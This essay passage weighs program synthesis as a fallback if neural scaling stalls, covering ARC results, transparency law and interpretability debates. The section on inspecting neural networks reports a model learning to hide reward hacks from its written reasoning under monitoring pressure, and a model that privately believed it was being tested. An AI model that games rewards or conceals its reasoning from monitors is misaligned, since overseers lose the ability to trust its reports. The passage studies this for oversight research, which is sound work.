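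In 2024, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* that the computing power used in the largest training runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when a run might use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's. They found that electricity and chip supply were the tightest constraints. If spending froze before 2030, scaling would slow but not stop, because computing would probably still get cheaper. Knoop estimated that the cost of computing falls by a factor of 100 per decade over the long run. At that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 1.6 times as much computing each year as the year before.

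That slower growth might not slow AI as much if researchers could get much more out of the same machines. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed about this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published in November. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that automated researchers will soon speed up AI progress dramatically. Erdil doubts that better software on a roughly fixed pool of computing could do so for long, and gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years. If Kokotajlo is right, a resource limit might barely interrupt progress. If Erdil is right, the limit would matter more, and so would a method that used computing differently.

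Erdil has longer timelines than Kokotajlo, but he doesn't forecast a stall. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Yet he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Longer AI timelines give the fallback more time to become useful. If the chance of a stall were 1% a year, an invented figure, the chance of one would be 2% within two years and 13% by 2040. A funder who expects full automation in 2028 also has less reason to preserve program synthesis, because automated researchers could probably rebuild it.

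### Gaps that program search could and couldn't fill

The best evidence for any kind of stall is that models did worse on the tasks requiring judgement in METR's November update than they did on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can use reinforcement learning in those fields because software can check answers automatically.

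This pattern makes program search a weaker fallback, because program search also needs automatic checks. It could hardly design a useful evaluation if nobody could write down what makes one useful. It does best on jobs with a clear test and an exact answer, which are close to the ones on which neural networks have been improving fastest.

Continual learning is a more promising candidate. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten took part in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion held in September. According to a Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张), he observed that networks begin to lose older abilities after hundreds of small training updates. Reinforcement learning preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge.

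A library of programs doesn't have this problem in the same form, because adding a function widens the search but leaves the existing functions unchanged. Nobody in the discussion proposed program-based AI as the answer. A language model that keeps notes and reusable code in files could also get some of the same benefit.

O'Neill also described something like a plateau, in which the current combination of reinforcement learning and transformers, the networks behind language models, might be far from the best possible learner, and progress might require an invention that today's AI can't make. That scenario would be the strongest reason to keep a reserve of different methods. When asked for the most likely reason there would be no explosion by 2036, Schulman and Millidge pointed instead to poor judgement and the gap between test results and the real world, neither of which program search would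 obviously solve.

### Chollet and Knoop's argument

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles in 2019, and Mike Knoop, his co-founder of the ARC Prize contest, gave the most detailed argument that program search could supply something neural networks lack. In 2024, they distinguished two ways of forming a general idea. One is to compare things by how close they are on a continuous scale, as a person does when recognising a face from a new angle. The other is to look for an exact match in structure, as a programmer does when noticing that two pieces of code differ in only one step.

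Neural networks are good at the first, but the two men argued that networks are poor at the second. Program search has the opposite strengths and needs far fewer examples, so the men wanted to use a network to narrow the search, as DreamCoder does.

Chollet went further, arguing that language models retrieve memorised programs and can't adapt to even slight novelty. "You cannot purely scale the current approach and get there," he said. In 2025, he and Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to pursue the combination they had recommended. If Ndea continues to employ program synthesis specialists, a public fund has less to pay for. But a start-up can change direction or close, and it doesn't have to publish what it learns.

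ARC was the main evidence for the claim that scaling wasn't enough, and the scores have changed enormously since 2024.

### The ARC tests and their record by method

The contest has used three versions of the test:

- **ARC-AGI-1**, from 2019, consists of the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier. Each has its own rule, which uses only ideas that nearly all people share, such as counting, movement and sameness.
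- **ARC-AGI-2**, from 2025, has the same format. Its designers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of the new ones combine two or more rules.
- **ARC-AGI-3**, from March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal.

On the first version, program search led for years. All the winning entries in the 2020 contest used it, while the language model GPT-3 scored 0%. Knoop and Chollet report that by October 2024, refined brute-force search had reached 36%, compared with 21% for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

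Systems combining program search with neural networks, as well as small networks, then moved ahead. Two examples won 2025 ARC Prize paper awards. SOAR, which trains a language model on records of its own program searches, reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with about 7 million weights, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The table shows the main results on ARC-AGI-2.

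| System | How it works or what it is | Puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, 2026 | Program search with no neural network | Public evaluation set | 13.33% |
| NVARC | Neural network, winner of the 2025 contest | Private | 24.03% |
| NVARC with AlexNot | Combination of the two | Contest leaderboard | 31.53% |
| Small network, 2026 | 76 million weights, trained from scratch | Contest leaderboard | 35.69% |
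| Frieder's agents, 2026 | Language model that writes and tests programs | Contest leaderboard | 87.22% |
| Fields Model | Winner of the 2026 contest | Private | 91.25% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable. Anyone can download the public evaluation puzzles with their answers, so a developer may tune a system to them, even by accident. The contest leaderboard uses hidden puzzles, and the final ranking uses a second hidden set. Developers can learn something from repeated leaderboard scores, but they can't learn anything from the second set until the contest ends. These differences are far too small to explain the gap between 13% and 91%.

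*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the organisers' target of 85% on the private puzzles. A year earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* reported scores of only 16.53% and 12.64% for second and third place. The prediction that language models could not adapt to new puzzles was wrong on this test.

But the idea of writing programs has done well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of a language model work separately on each puzzle, writing programs and testing them on the examples. Another agent then inspects the proposed solutions and revises the answers. This is close to the mixture of intuition and exact checking that Knoop and Chollet recommended, except that the language model writes the programs itself. They had wanted a neural network to guide a search through combinations of predefined operations.

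Frieder's agents also show that a small laboratory could still use a large neural network if scaling stopped. They run an openly available model with 176 billion weights, after the developers removed less useful parts and stored the rest at lower precision. The whole contest run took up to twelve hours on four modest graphics processors with no internet connection. A program-based alternative would have to improve on such a system.

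### AlexNot

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which Case and Danger built to see how far they could get without deep learning. AlexNot is useful to a funder because it shows what pure search can do with recent ideas but no neural network.

The system looks for the program that best compresses the examples. Each program's score is its length plus the number of bits needed to correct its errors, and lower is better. Suppose correcting one wrong square on a ten-by-ten grid takes about 10 bits, enough to give the position and the right colour. A 30-bit program with two wrong squares then scores 50, which beats a 60-bit program with no mistakes. If a change that adds 10 bits to the shorter program fixes both squares, its score falls to 40.

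Scoring programs by how well they compress the data gives imperfect programs partial credit, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't. Partial credit matters because AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters candidate programs and keeps those that compress the data better. If every imperfect program got the same score, the search couldn't favor the ones that were nearly right.

Pattern-matchers guide the search by looking for features that fit the kinds of ideas used in ARC. They do the job that a neural network does in DreamCoder. AlexNot returns a range of programs, weighted by how plausible they are, and a person can read all of them.

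AlexNot's 13.33% is equivalent to 16 of the 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set. With so few puzzles, its rate on similar ones could plausibly be from about 8% to 20%. Case and Danger compare the result with the top three private scores of 2025. This is reasonable as a rough guide, but those scores come from a hidden set of puzzles, while AlexNot's comes from a public one.

AlexNot used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost about $0.000035, so all 120 puzzles cost less than half a cent. ARC Prize put the cost of the 2025 winner at $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. Some neural systems are also cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, which also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot scored somewhat higher on ARC-AGI-2 for far less money.

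Low cost matters most when resources are limited, but solving more puzzles may still be worth the expense. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles for contest entries, or about 42 cents per puzzle. If Frieder's agents use all of it, they solve about 74 more puzzles in every 100 than AlexNot, at roughly 56 cents for each extra solution. Anyone who values a solution at a dollar would pay for the neural system. AlexNot would be the better choice only for large numbers of problems whose solutions are each worth very little, or where no large network was available.

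Spending more on AlexNot might not improve it much. Its search is guided, so it may gain more from extra computing than a blind search would, but its low price doesn't show how it would perform with a large budget.

Combining AlexNot with NVARC comes closer to showing what program search could add to an existing network if scaling stalled. AlexNot can process all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware, which leaves nearly all the allotted time for the network. Together they scored 31.53%, compared with 24.03% for NVARC in the 2025 contest. The two scores come from different hidden sets, so the true gain may not be 7.5 points, but AlexNot still seems to have solved some puzzles that the network missed.

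No addition to the 2026 winner could gain more than 8.75 points. The code for AlexNot and the winning entries is public, so a researcher could easily add AlexNot to several of those entries and count the extra puzzles solved. If the gain fell to zero as the networks improved, that would suggest that program search mostly duplicates what better networks can do. If the gain persisted, supporters of keeping program-based AI in reserve would have better evidence than they have now.

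Case and Danger want AI to become more symbolic, with neural networks still playing a part, and they describe AlexNot as a proof of concept. They acknowledge that Claude models helped with the code and research. AlexNot's finished search contains no neural network, but a team without help from neural networks might take longer to reproduce it.

### What frozen networks could still gain

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much room for improvement a network can have after training. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline, and an agent gets 100% only if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. A low score can therefore reflect wasted moves as well as unfinished levels.

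In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games (AlexNot's identical score was on a different test). In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised this to 95.35% without changing the model's weights. Their software, Schema, has the model identify the objects in a game and write the rules as an executable program. Schema tests the program against everything the agent has seen, then uses it to plan. When a prediction fails, the model revises the program. Zeng and colleagues also reran games that scored below 80, using a higher model setting, and kept the better result. This helped the total but can't explain most of the increase.

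This is the best evidence that explicit programs could add a lot to a frozen network. But a large language model generated the programs, so the evidence supports the versions of the fallback that companies already pay for. Other changes also helped. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a large gain just from letting the same model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories.

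By September, a newer network, GPT-6 Astra, needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on hidden games with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. A full run cost between $17,000 and $48,000, depending on the settings. Astra described the games' mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking what was happening.

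Gary Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he also stressed that nobody outside OpenAI knew how robust the ability was, and he expected problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The latest results continue the trend. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the standard software with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3% and Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8%. With adapters, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% and Gemini 97.5%. In the contest itself, where entries must run offline on limited hardware, the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

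Tufa's experience suggests caution about preserving specialised tools. ARC Prize reported that hand-crafted tools had lowered the score of the team's earlier prize-winning agent, which also wrote code. It attributed the agent's gains to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text.

While networks keep improving, specialised software built around them may soon become obsolete, because the next model often works without it. If networks stopped improving, software like Schema could keep its advantage for years. That would make program synthesis more valuable than it is today, but as a fallback it would have to compete with all the other efforts to get more out of the same networks.

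### What exists outside puzzles

ARC puzzles have complete, exact data, so the examples are enough to determine whether a program fits, but most measurements of the world contain errors. Case and Danger therefore also built AlexNot-ODE, which rediscovers differential equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse, noisy records of how something changed over time. Rewarding compression helps here, because a program that reproduced every random error would have to be very long. Rediscovering known equations is a fair first test, but a scientist would need the method to find new ones.

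The Probabilistic Computing Project at MIT, led by Vikash Mansinghka, has worked on noisy data for much longer. Its researchers write *probabilistic programs*, which include random choices, so each run produces a possible dataset. Inference works backwards from real data to the choices that probably produced them. A program for a shop's monthly sales might combine a rising trend, a yearly cycle and random variation. Given the sales figures, inference estimates how steep the trend is and how strong the cycle is.

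A person can write such a program, or a system can search for one, as in *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (2019) by Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues. Their system built programs from the components of a domain-specific language and gave more weight to those that were simpler and explained the data better. Its forecasts included a measure of uncertainty, and users could tell from the programs whether it had found a trend or a cycle.

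Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023) made the search 10 to 100 times faster in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*. On 1,428 economic data sets, their method forecast more accurately than widely used statistical and neural methods. Neural forecasting has developed since then, so the comparison needs repeating. But the task was practical, the data were real and messy, and no language model wrote the programs.

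The method works because forecasting has a small, natural set of building blocks. Trends, cycles and sudden changes describe a great many data sets, so a search can find good models by combining them. Nobody has found an equally small set for ordinary language, photographs or a company's software. A system that forecasts sales well still couldn't read a customer's complaint, and adding that ability would usually require a neural network.

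If neural scaling stalled, program-based AI would have its best chance in jobs where data are scarce, the building blocks are known and users want to see the rule, such as forecasting, scientific modelling and some kinds of control. Neural networks could still handle language and images. Research kept as a fallback for such a stall should test program-based methods on those jobs, combined with the best available networks, because another good score on grid puzzles would be little evidence of how much users would benefit.

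## Whether transparency rules would favour synthesized programs

Program search suits forecasting and scientific modelling partly because users want to see the rule. A transparency law could make this a legal requirement and so create demand for program-based AI even while neural networks kept improving, but the amount of demand would depend on what exactly the law required. Lawmakers can require *documents* about how a developer built and tested a system, *reasons* for a particular decision, or a *mechanism* that an inspector can follow from input to output. Developers of neural networks can write documents and usually supply reasons of some kind, so only a requirement for an inspectable mechanism would push them towards a different kind of system.

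### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess whether someone is creditworthy. Large language models come under a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

| Article | Main duty | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Developers give deployers (the organisations that use a high-risk system) instructions, and make its output clear enough to interpret | Mostly documents |
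| 14 | People can interpret a high-risk system's output, override it and stop it | Human control |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Reasons |
| 53 | Developers of general-purpose models document training and testing, and publish a summary of the training data | Documents |
| 55 | Developers of the most capable models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Documents and tests |

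Article 13 comes closest to regulating design, because it requires developers to build systems whose output deployers can interpret. But developers only have to describe features that help explain an output "where applicable". Article 14 mentions the interpretation tools available to the people overseeing a system, which suggests that lawmakers expected them to examine opaque systems with separate tools.

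The right to an explanation applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank might say that its system scored the application, that a member of staff relied on the score, and that missed payments were the main factor. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would require accurate reasons, but a bank could still use any system that allowed it to find them.

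The Act's timetable also matters for keeping program-based research in reserve. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on Annex III systems. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

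A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly bought time.

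More than six years will have passed between the proposal and the main high-risk rules taking effect. If researchers could rebuild program-based AI in that time, keeping the research alive beforehand would do little to prepare for such rules. Lawmakers also delayed the rules when industry lacked the means to comply, and they might do so again if no inspectable system were on the market.

### Explaining a refused loan

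Lenders in the United States have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give an applicant the main reasons for a refusal, or say how to request them. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe the factors the lender considered, so "your score was too low" isn't enough. But the official commentary doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason.

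The commentary accepts a simple method for scorecards, which award points for each factor. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. A lender with a neural network can do something similar by changing one input at a time to a typical value and recording how the result changes.

That method can miss the real reasons. Suppose a lender uses this short program:

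1. Refuse if the applicant missed three or more payments in the past year.
2. Refuse if yearly debt repayments exceed 45% of income.
3. Otherwise approve.

The program refuses an applicant who missed four payments, earns $30,000 and repays $15,000 a year. If a tester changes only the missed payments to zero, the program still refuses, because repayments are 50% of income. If the tester lowers only the repayments, it still refuses, because of the missed payments. The tester could therefore conclude that neither factor mattered, although each was enough for a refusal.

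The tester could change two inputs at once, but a system with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, and some decisions depend on three or more inputs together. Anyone who reads the program can find both reasons immediately and tell the applicant that the application would be approved with no more than two missed payments and repayments of at most $13,500.

A readable program would therefore help a lender give accurate reasons, but it might not satisfy the law by itself. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitled the customer to an understandable account of how the check had used their data. A complex formula or algorithm would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company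 that uses a neural network can often produce such an explanation by rerunning the network with different data.

### Proposals that go further

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for requiring interpretable models in 2019. She objected to using an opaque model for high-stakes decisions and then explaining it with a second, simpler one. A simpler model that always agreed with the original could replace it, but if the two sometimes disagreed, some people would receive false reasons for the decisions about them. Rudin also disputed the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns.

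One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial system that some US courts used to predict whether a defendant would be arrested again. It could use more than 130 pieces of information. A method called CORELS searched for a short list of if-then rules and found one that used only age, sex and past offences. On records from a Florida county, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS is in effect pure search in a very small domain-specific language. It eliminates whole groups of lists that can't be the best and proves that none beats the one it returns, given the data and a penalty for length.

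Rudin suggested forbidding opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Such a rule would favour a change of architecture. It would also make research on interpretable models more valuable, because nobody could enforce the rule in a field until someone had built an equally accurate one there. But Rudin's evidence concerned tabular data and predates today's language models, so it gives little reason to expect an equally accurate, readable replacement for a system that understands speech or writes software.

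For some public decisions, French law already requires more than documents and brief reasons. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council ruled that officials may not base a decision about a person solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval. They must also be able to explain in detail, in terms the person can understand, how the system handled the case. Officials could still use a neural network whose weights no longer change, but a readable program would make the explanation much easier to give.

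Even a strict transparency rule might create little demand for program synthesis, because banks could return to scorecards, which they know well, or write the rules by hand. The AI Act may encourage hand-written rules, since its preamble excludes systems whose rules were defined solely by people. A bank that switched from a neural network to a synthesized program would probably keep all its duties as a user of AI, while one that wrote its own rules might escape them. Program synthesis would add most for decisions that are too complex for a scorecard, such as those that depend on the order of events in a long record.

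Companies already pay for language models that write programs, so a transparency rule would strengthen the case for a separate fund only if lawmakers also required the development process to be open to inspection.

### A readable program and an unreadable library

The loan program is easy to read because it is short and its names are familiar. A system that learns a library might express the second rule like this:

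- f3(x, n) = the average of column n in record x over the past 12 months
- f7(a, b) = whether a is greater than 0.45 × b
- f12(x) = f7(f3(x, 4), f3(x, 9))

If column 4 contains debt repayments and column 9 contains income, f12 checks whether repayments exceed 45% of income. An engineer could work that out in a few minutes. But a compression rule saves a fragment because it recurs, whether or not it represents one idea. The same f7 might appear in a program that compares expected flood damage with the value of a house, where "debt too high" would be a misleading name for it, even though it fits the debt program.

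A program also becomes harder to read as its functions call other functions. If each one calls three others, a function six levels above the basic operations may depend on as many as 1,092 more. At two minutes each, an inspector would need about 36 hours to read them. With ten levels, the maximum is 88,572 functions, or about a year and a half of full-time work. A good library reuses functions, so the real numbers would be lower, but an inspector would also have to check that each shared function suited every use.

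DreamCoder's library was easier to understand because programmers already had names for the steps it used to get from filtering a list to sorting one. AlexNot's puzzle programs are readable too, but the puzzles have short rules. Neither system shows that people could read a library of thousands of unfamiliar learned ideas.

### Wentworth's argument about labels

John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, doubts that explicit models are more interpretable at all. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (Wentworth, 2022) starts with a standard diagram of cause and effect. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret, but the mathematics would give the same results if random strings replaced words like "rain" and "sprinkler".

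The same mathematics could describe a case where season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect how well someone sleeps, which affects how much they get done the next day. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world, and a label doesn't establish that. A variable called "tree" may not track trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as checking whether a neuron responds to trees.

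The loan program can have this fault. Suppose the "income" column contains zero whenever an employer didn't answer the bank's letter. The program then refuses every applicant who has debt repayments and whose employer didn't answer. An inspector would find nothing wrong in the three rules and would have to examine the data to discover the error.

Labels can also create false confidence. Wentworth suggests that people may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody can mistake an unlabelled neuron for something they understand. A regulator might approve a program just because its variable names looked sensible.

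A commenter on the post argued that models are hard to interpret because they are learned. People can build an interpretable neural network by choosing what each neuron means and setting the weights by hand, and they can build an interpretable diagram the same way. When a machine builds either one from data, nobody has chosen what the parts mean. Synthesized programs are also built by machines, so being programs doesn't by itself make them interpretable.

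### Replies from people who build such systems

A researcher in probabilistic programming replied that a program's structure, as well as its names, can help people understand it. In the forecasting system by Saad and colleagues, for example, a user can spot a yearly cycle in a program whatever its variables are called, and software can search thousands of programs for such cycles. Another system, which learned to draw handwritten characters, built each character from pen strokes.

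In both cases people designed the language, so the building blocks had meanings before the search began. Sutton drew the opposite advice from the history of AI. A narrow language helps people recognise what the system has found, though it gives the system less freedom to find its own concepts than a general language would. Funders who want a fallback in case of a transparency rule should therefore give more weight to designed languages than funders preparing for a scaling stall.

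The researcher also expected language models to help name functions, since they could already suggest clearer names for deliberately obscured code. A suggested name may be wrong, but an engineer can check the name by running the function on new inputs. This check works less well for a function like f7, whose meaning changes from program to program.

Formal tools can answer some questions without names. For example, a lender may want to know whether a higher income could ever turn an approval into a refusal. In the loan program it can't, because a higher income only raises the limit on repayments, and a solver can prove this for every possible applicant. Similar tools exist for neural networks, but they have worked best on small ones. Income is still only a number in the proof, so the proof would not reveal the missing letters from employers.

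Another reply was that engineers know how a program-based AI's language runs a program, even when they don't know what the program means. Suppose researchers discovered that a neural network was performing a known method of statistical inference on a huge diagram of causes. That would be major progress, even if they couldn't interpret most of the diagram. Someone who builds the system from an inference method and a diagram has that knowledge from the start, and engineers who build program-based AI similarly start out knowing how its parts fit together.

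### Byrnes's worry about size

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth's title was too strong. A model that needs 5 unlabelled numbers is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same job, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't understand either one, even though the ratio is the same.

Byrnes's main concern was the second case. He imagined researchers trying to synthesize a program that described the whole world. It would have to include that tyres are usually black, when people consider white clothes tasteless, and which inequality to try on a given kind of maths problem. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated than the one for handwritten characters. Nobody had explained how people would keep its structure readable, or how software would attach English labels to a great physicist's intuitions.

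An inspector who read one of Cyc's 25 million rules each minute would need about 200 working years to finish, and people wrote those rules for other people to read. An inspector who read only a sample could miss a dangerous rule, because one rule can change the effect of many others.

The probabilistic programming researcher offered the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator as counterexamples. All three are large models of parts of the world. No one person may understand all of any of them, but engineers can find and change the part that handles light or infection. The researcher admitted that program synthesis was still at an early stage in producing anything like them. Byrnes replied that being easier to read than neural networks wasn't enough, because both kinds of system might be unreadable by the time they reached artificial general intelligence,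 meaning AI as broadly capable as people.

The counterexamples show that size alone doesn't make software unreadable. But people planned those programs in parts that others could maintain, and fixed names and boundaries that caused confusion. DreamCoder's compression rule rewards short code without checking whether people can understand it. A research group could add a check, such as keeping a new function only if engineers can predict what it will do on new inputs. That would probably make the library less compact and the search slower. Most transparency laws would apply to limited decisions such as loans, where these drawbacks might be acceptable and the programs would be far smaller than the one Byrnes feared.

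### Whether programs would be safer

A program that is hard to read can still be safer if its language limits what it can do. FlashFill's language can only manipulate text. Even a million-line program in that language couldn't open a network connection or send an email, because no combination of its operations does either. An engineer can check this by inspecting the language and the software that runs it, without reading every program.

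One commenter on Wentworth's post argued that, in general, more structure leaves less room for dangerous computations and gives inspectors less to examine. Another thought that building a system from parts with planned roles might let developers scale it further before it became catastrophically misaligned (pursued aims its developers didn't intend), but expected the system to perform much worse, because training a whole system at once is so effective.

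This protection weakens as the language gains commands. A program that controls a robot needs commands that move things, and a program that manages a company's accounts needs permission to make payments. Python gives a program access to most of what the computer can do unless engineers isolate the program. Even a restricted language cannot prevent every harm, because the loan program can still refuse the wrong people without any dangerous commands.

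### What neural networks can now offer an inspector

Inspectors can examine a neural network in two main ways. They can read its chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working on a problem, or study its internal activity, a field called interpretability. Both methods have become useful but have serious weaknesses.

A model's written reasoning may leave out what mattered, even though it looks like the kind of explanation a regulator would want. Google found evidence of this after it accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for *reward hacks*, which are shortcuts that score well in training without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures.

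During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

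A law could create the same pressure. If regulators punished companies when a model's reasoning looked suspicious, developers might train models to write more acceptable reasoning without changing what the models do. A synthesized program has an advantage here because an inspector reads the same code that the computer runs. Its names and comments can mislead, but the program can't carry out a step that is missing from both its code and the software it calls.

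Models may also need written reasoning less as they improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This makes the study of internal activity more urgent. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to concentrate on fully explaining neural networks by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This proved difficult, and in December 2026 the team announced that it now focuses on safety research likely to be useful immediately or within 18 months. Tools that translate internal activity into text had been more successful and now support some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its products, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.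 Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change of focus a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these translation tools. The tool uses two copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second is trained to recover the numbers from the description alone. The first is also rewarded when the recovery is accurate, so its description has to carry information about the model's internal state.

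Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases where the model believed that someone was testing it but didn't say so. They also checked the findings with other methods. That was important because the training rewards any text from which the second copy can recover the numbers, even if the text isn't true or a person would misunderstand it.

Wentworth's label problem also appears inside neural networks. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two *features*, patterns of activity that researchers treat as units of meaning, that both seemed to represent green. When the researchers suppressed the first, the model said that grass was red, but it still said green when they suppressed the second. The second feature turned out to concern the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and suppressing it made the model give the code for blue when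 asked for the one for green.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could identify which of three to five similar features had affected an answer. The model ranked the features, and the researchers scored each ranking from 0, with the right feature first, to 1, with the right feature last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Given the usual descriptions, the model averaged 0.446. Adding information about which later features each one influenced improved the average to 0.355, still much closer to guessing than to a perfect score. The test covered only ten groups of features.

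In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic. Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Part of that evidence was a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image network were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design. Cammarata thinks, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

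If Cammarata is right, neural networks could meet some demands for an inspectable mechanism, and program-based AI would lose much of its advantage. But understanding most neurons individually doesn't explain how billions of them combine to produce a decision. Large programs have a similar problem, since an inspector who understood every function in a large library might still not know what the whole program would do. For a decision as small as a loan, a lender can avoid both problems by using a program short enough to read in full.

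## Whether a crisis would lead to a change of paradigm

A lender can replace a neural network with a short program for one kind of decision and keep neural networks for everything else. A crisis could force a much wider change, because a government might withdraw large neural networks from many uses at once. But even a serious accident would create demand for program-based AI only if several other things followed.

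### The steps from an accident to a switch

1. A company or government restricts neural networks because of the accident.
2. The restriction lasts long enough for people to build and install something else.
3. Someone with authority and money backs a different method instead of waiting for neural networks to return.
4. The restriction allows that method.
5. The method is good enough for the jobs people need done.

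The whole sequence can be very unlikely even if each step is fairly likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accident leading to restrictions has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that the later steps have chances of 20%, 10%, 50% and 20%. The yearly chance of a switch is then 0.02%. With the four-year head start and $10 billion yearly benefit used earlier, the reserve would be worth $8 million a year as insurance against a crisis. That would justify an active research group at $2 million a year, but not a $50 million programme.

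The chances would probably rise together in a worse crisis. Suppose there is also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that raises the chances of the second and third steps to 80% and 50%. The yearly chance of a switch after a catastrophe is then 0.04%, twice the chance of one after an ordinary accident, although the catastrophe is only a tenth as likely. Most of the value of a crisis reserve may therefore come from events far worse than those of 2026.

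### What followed the incidents of 2026

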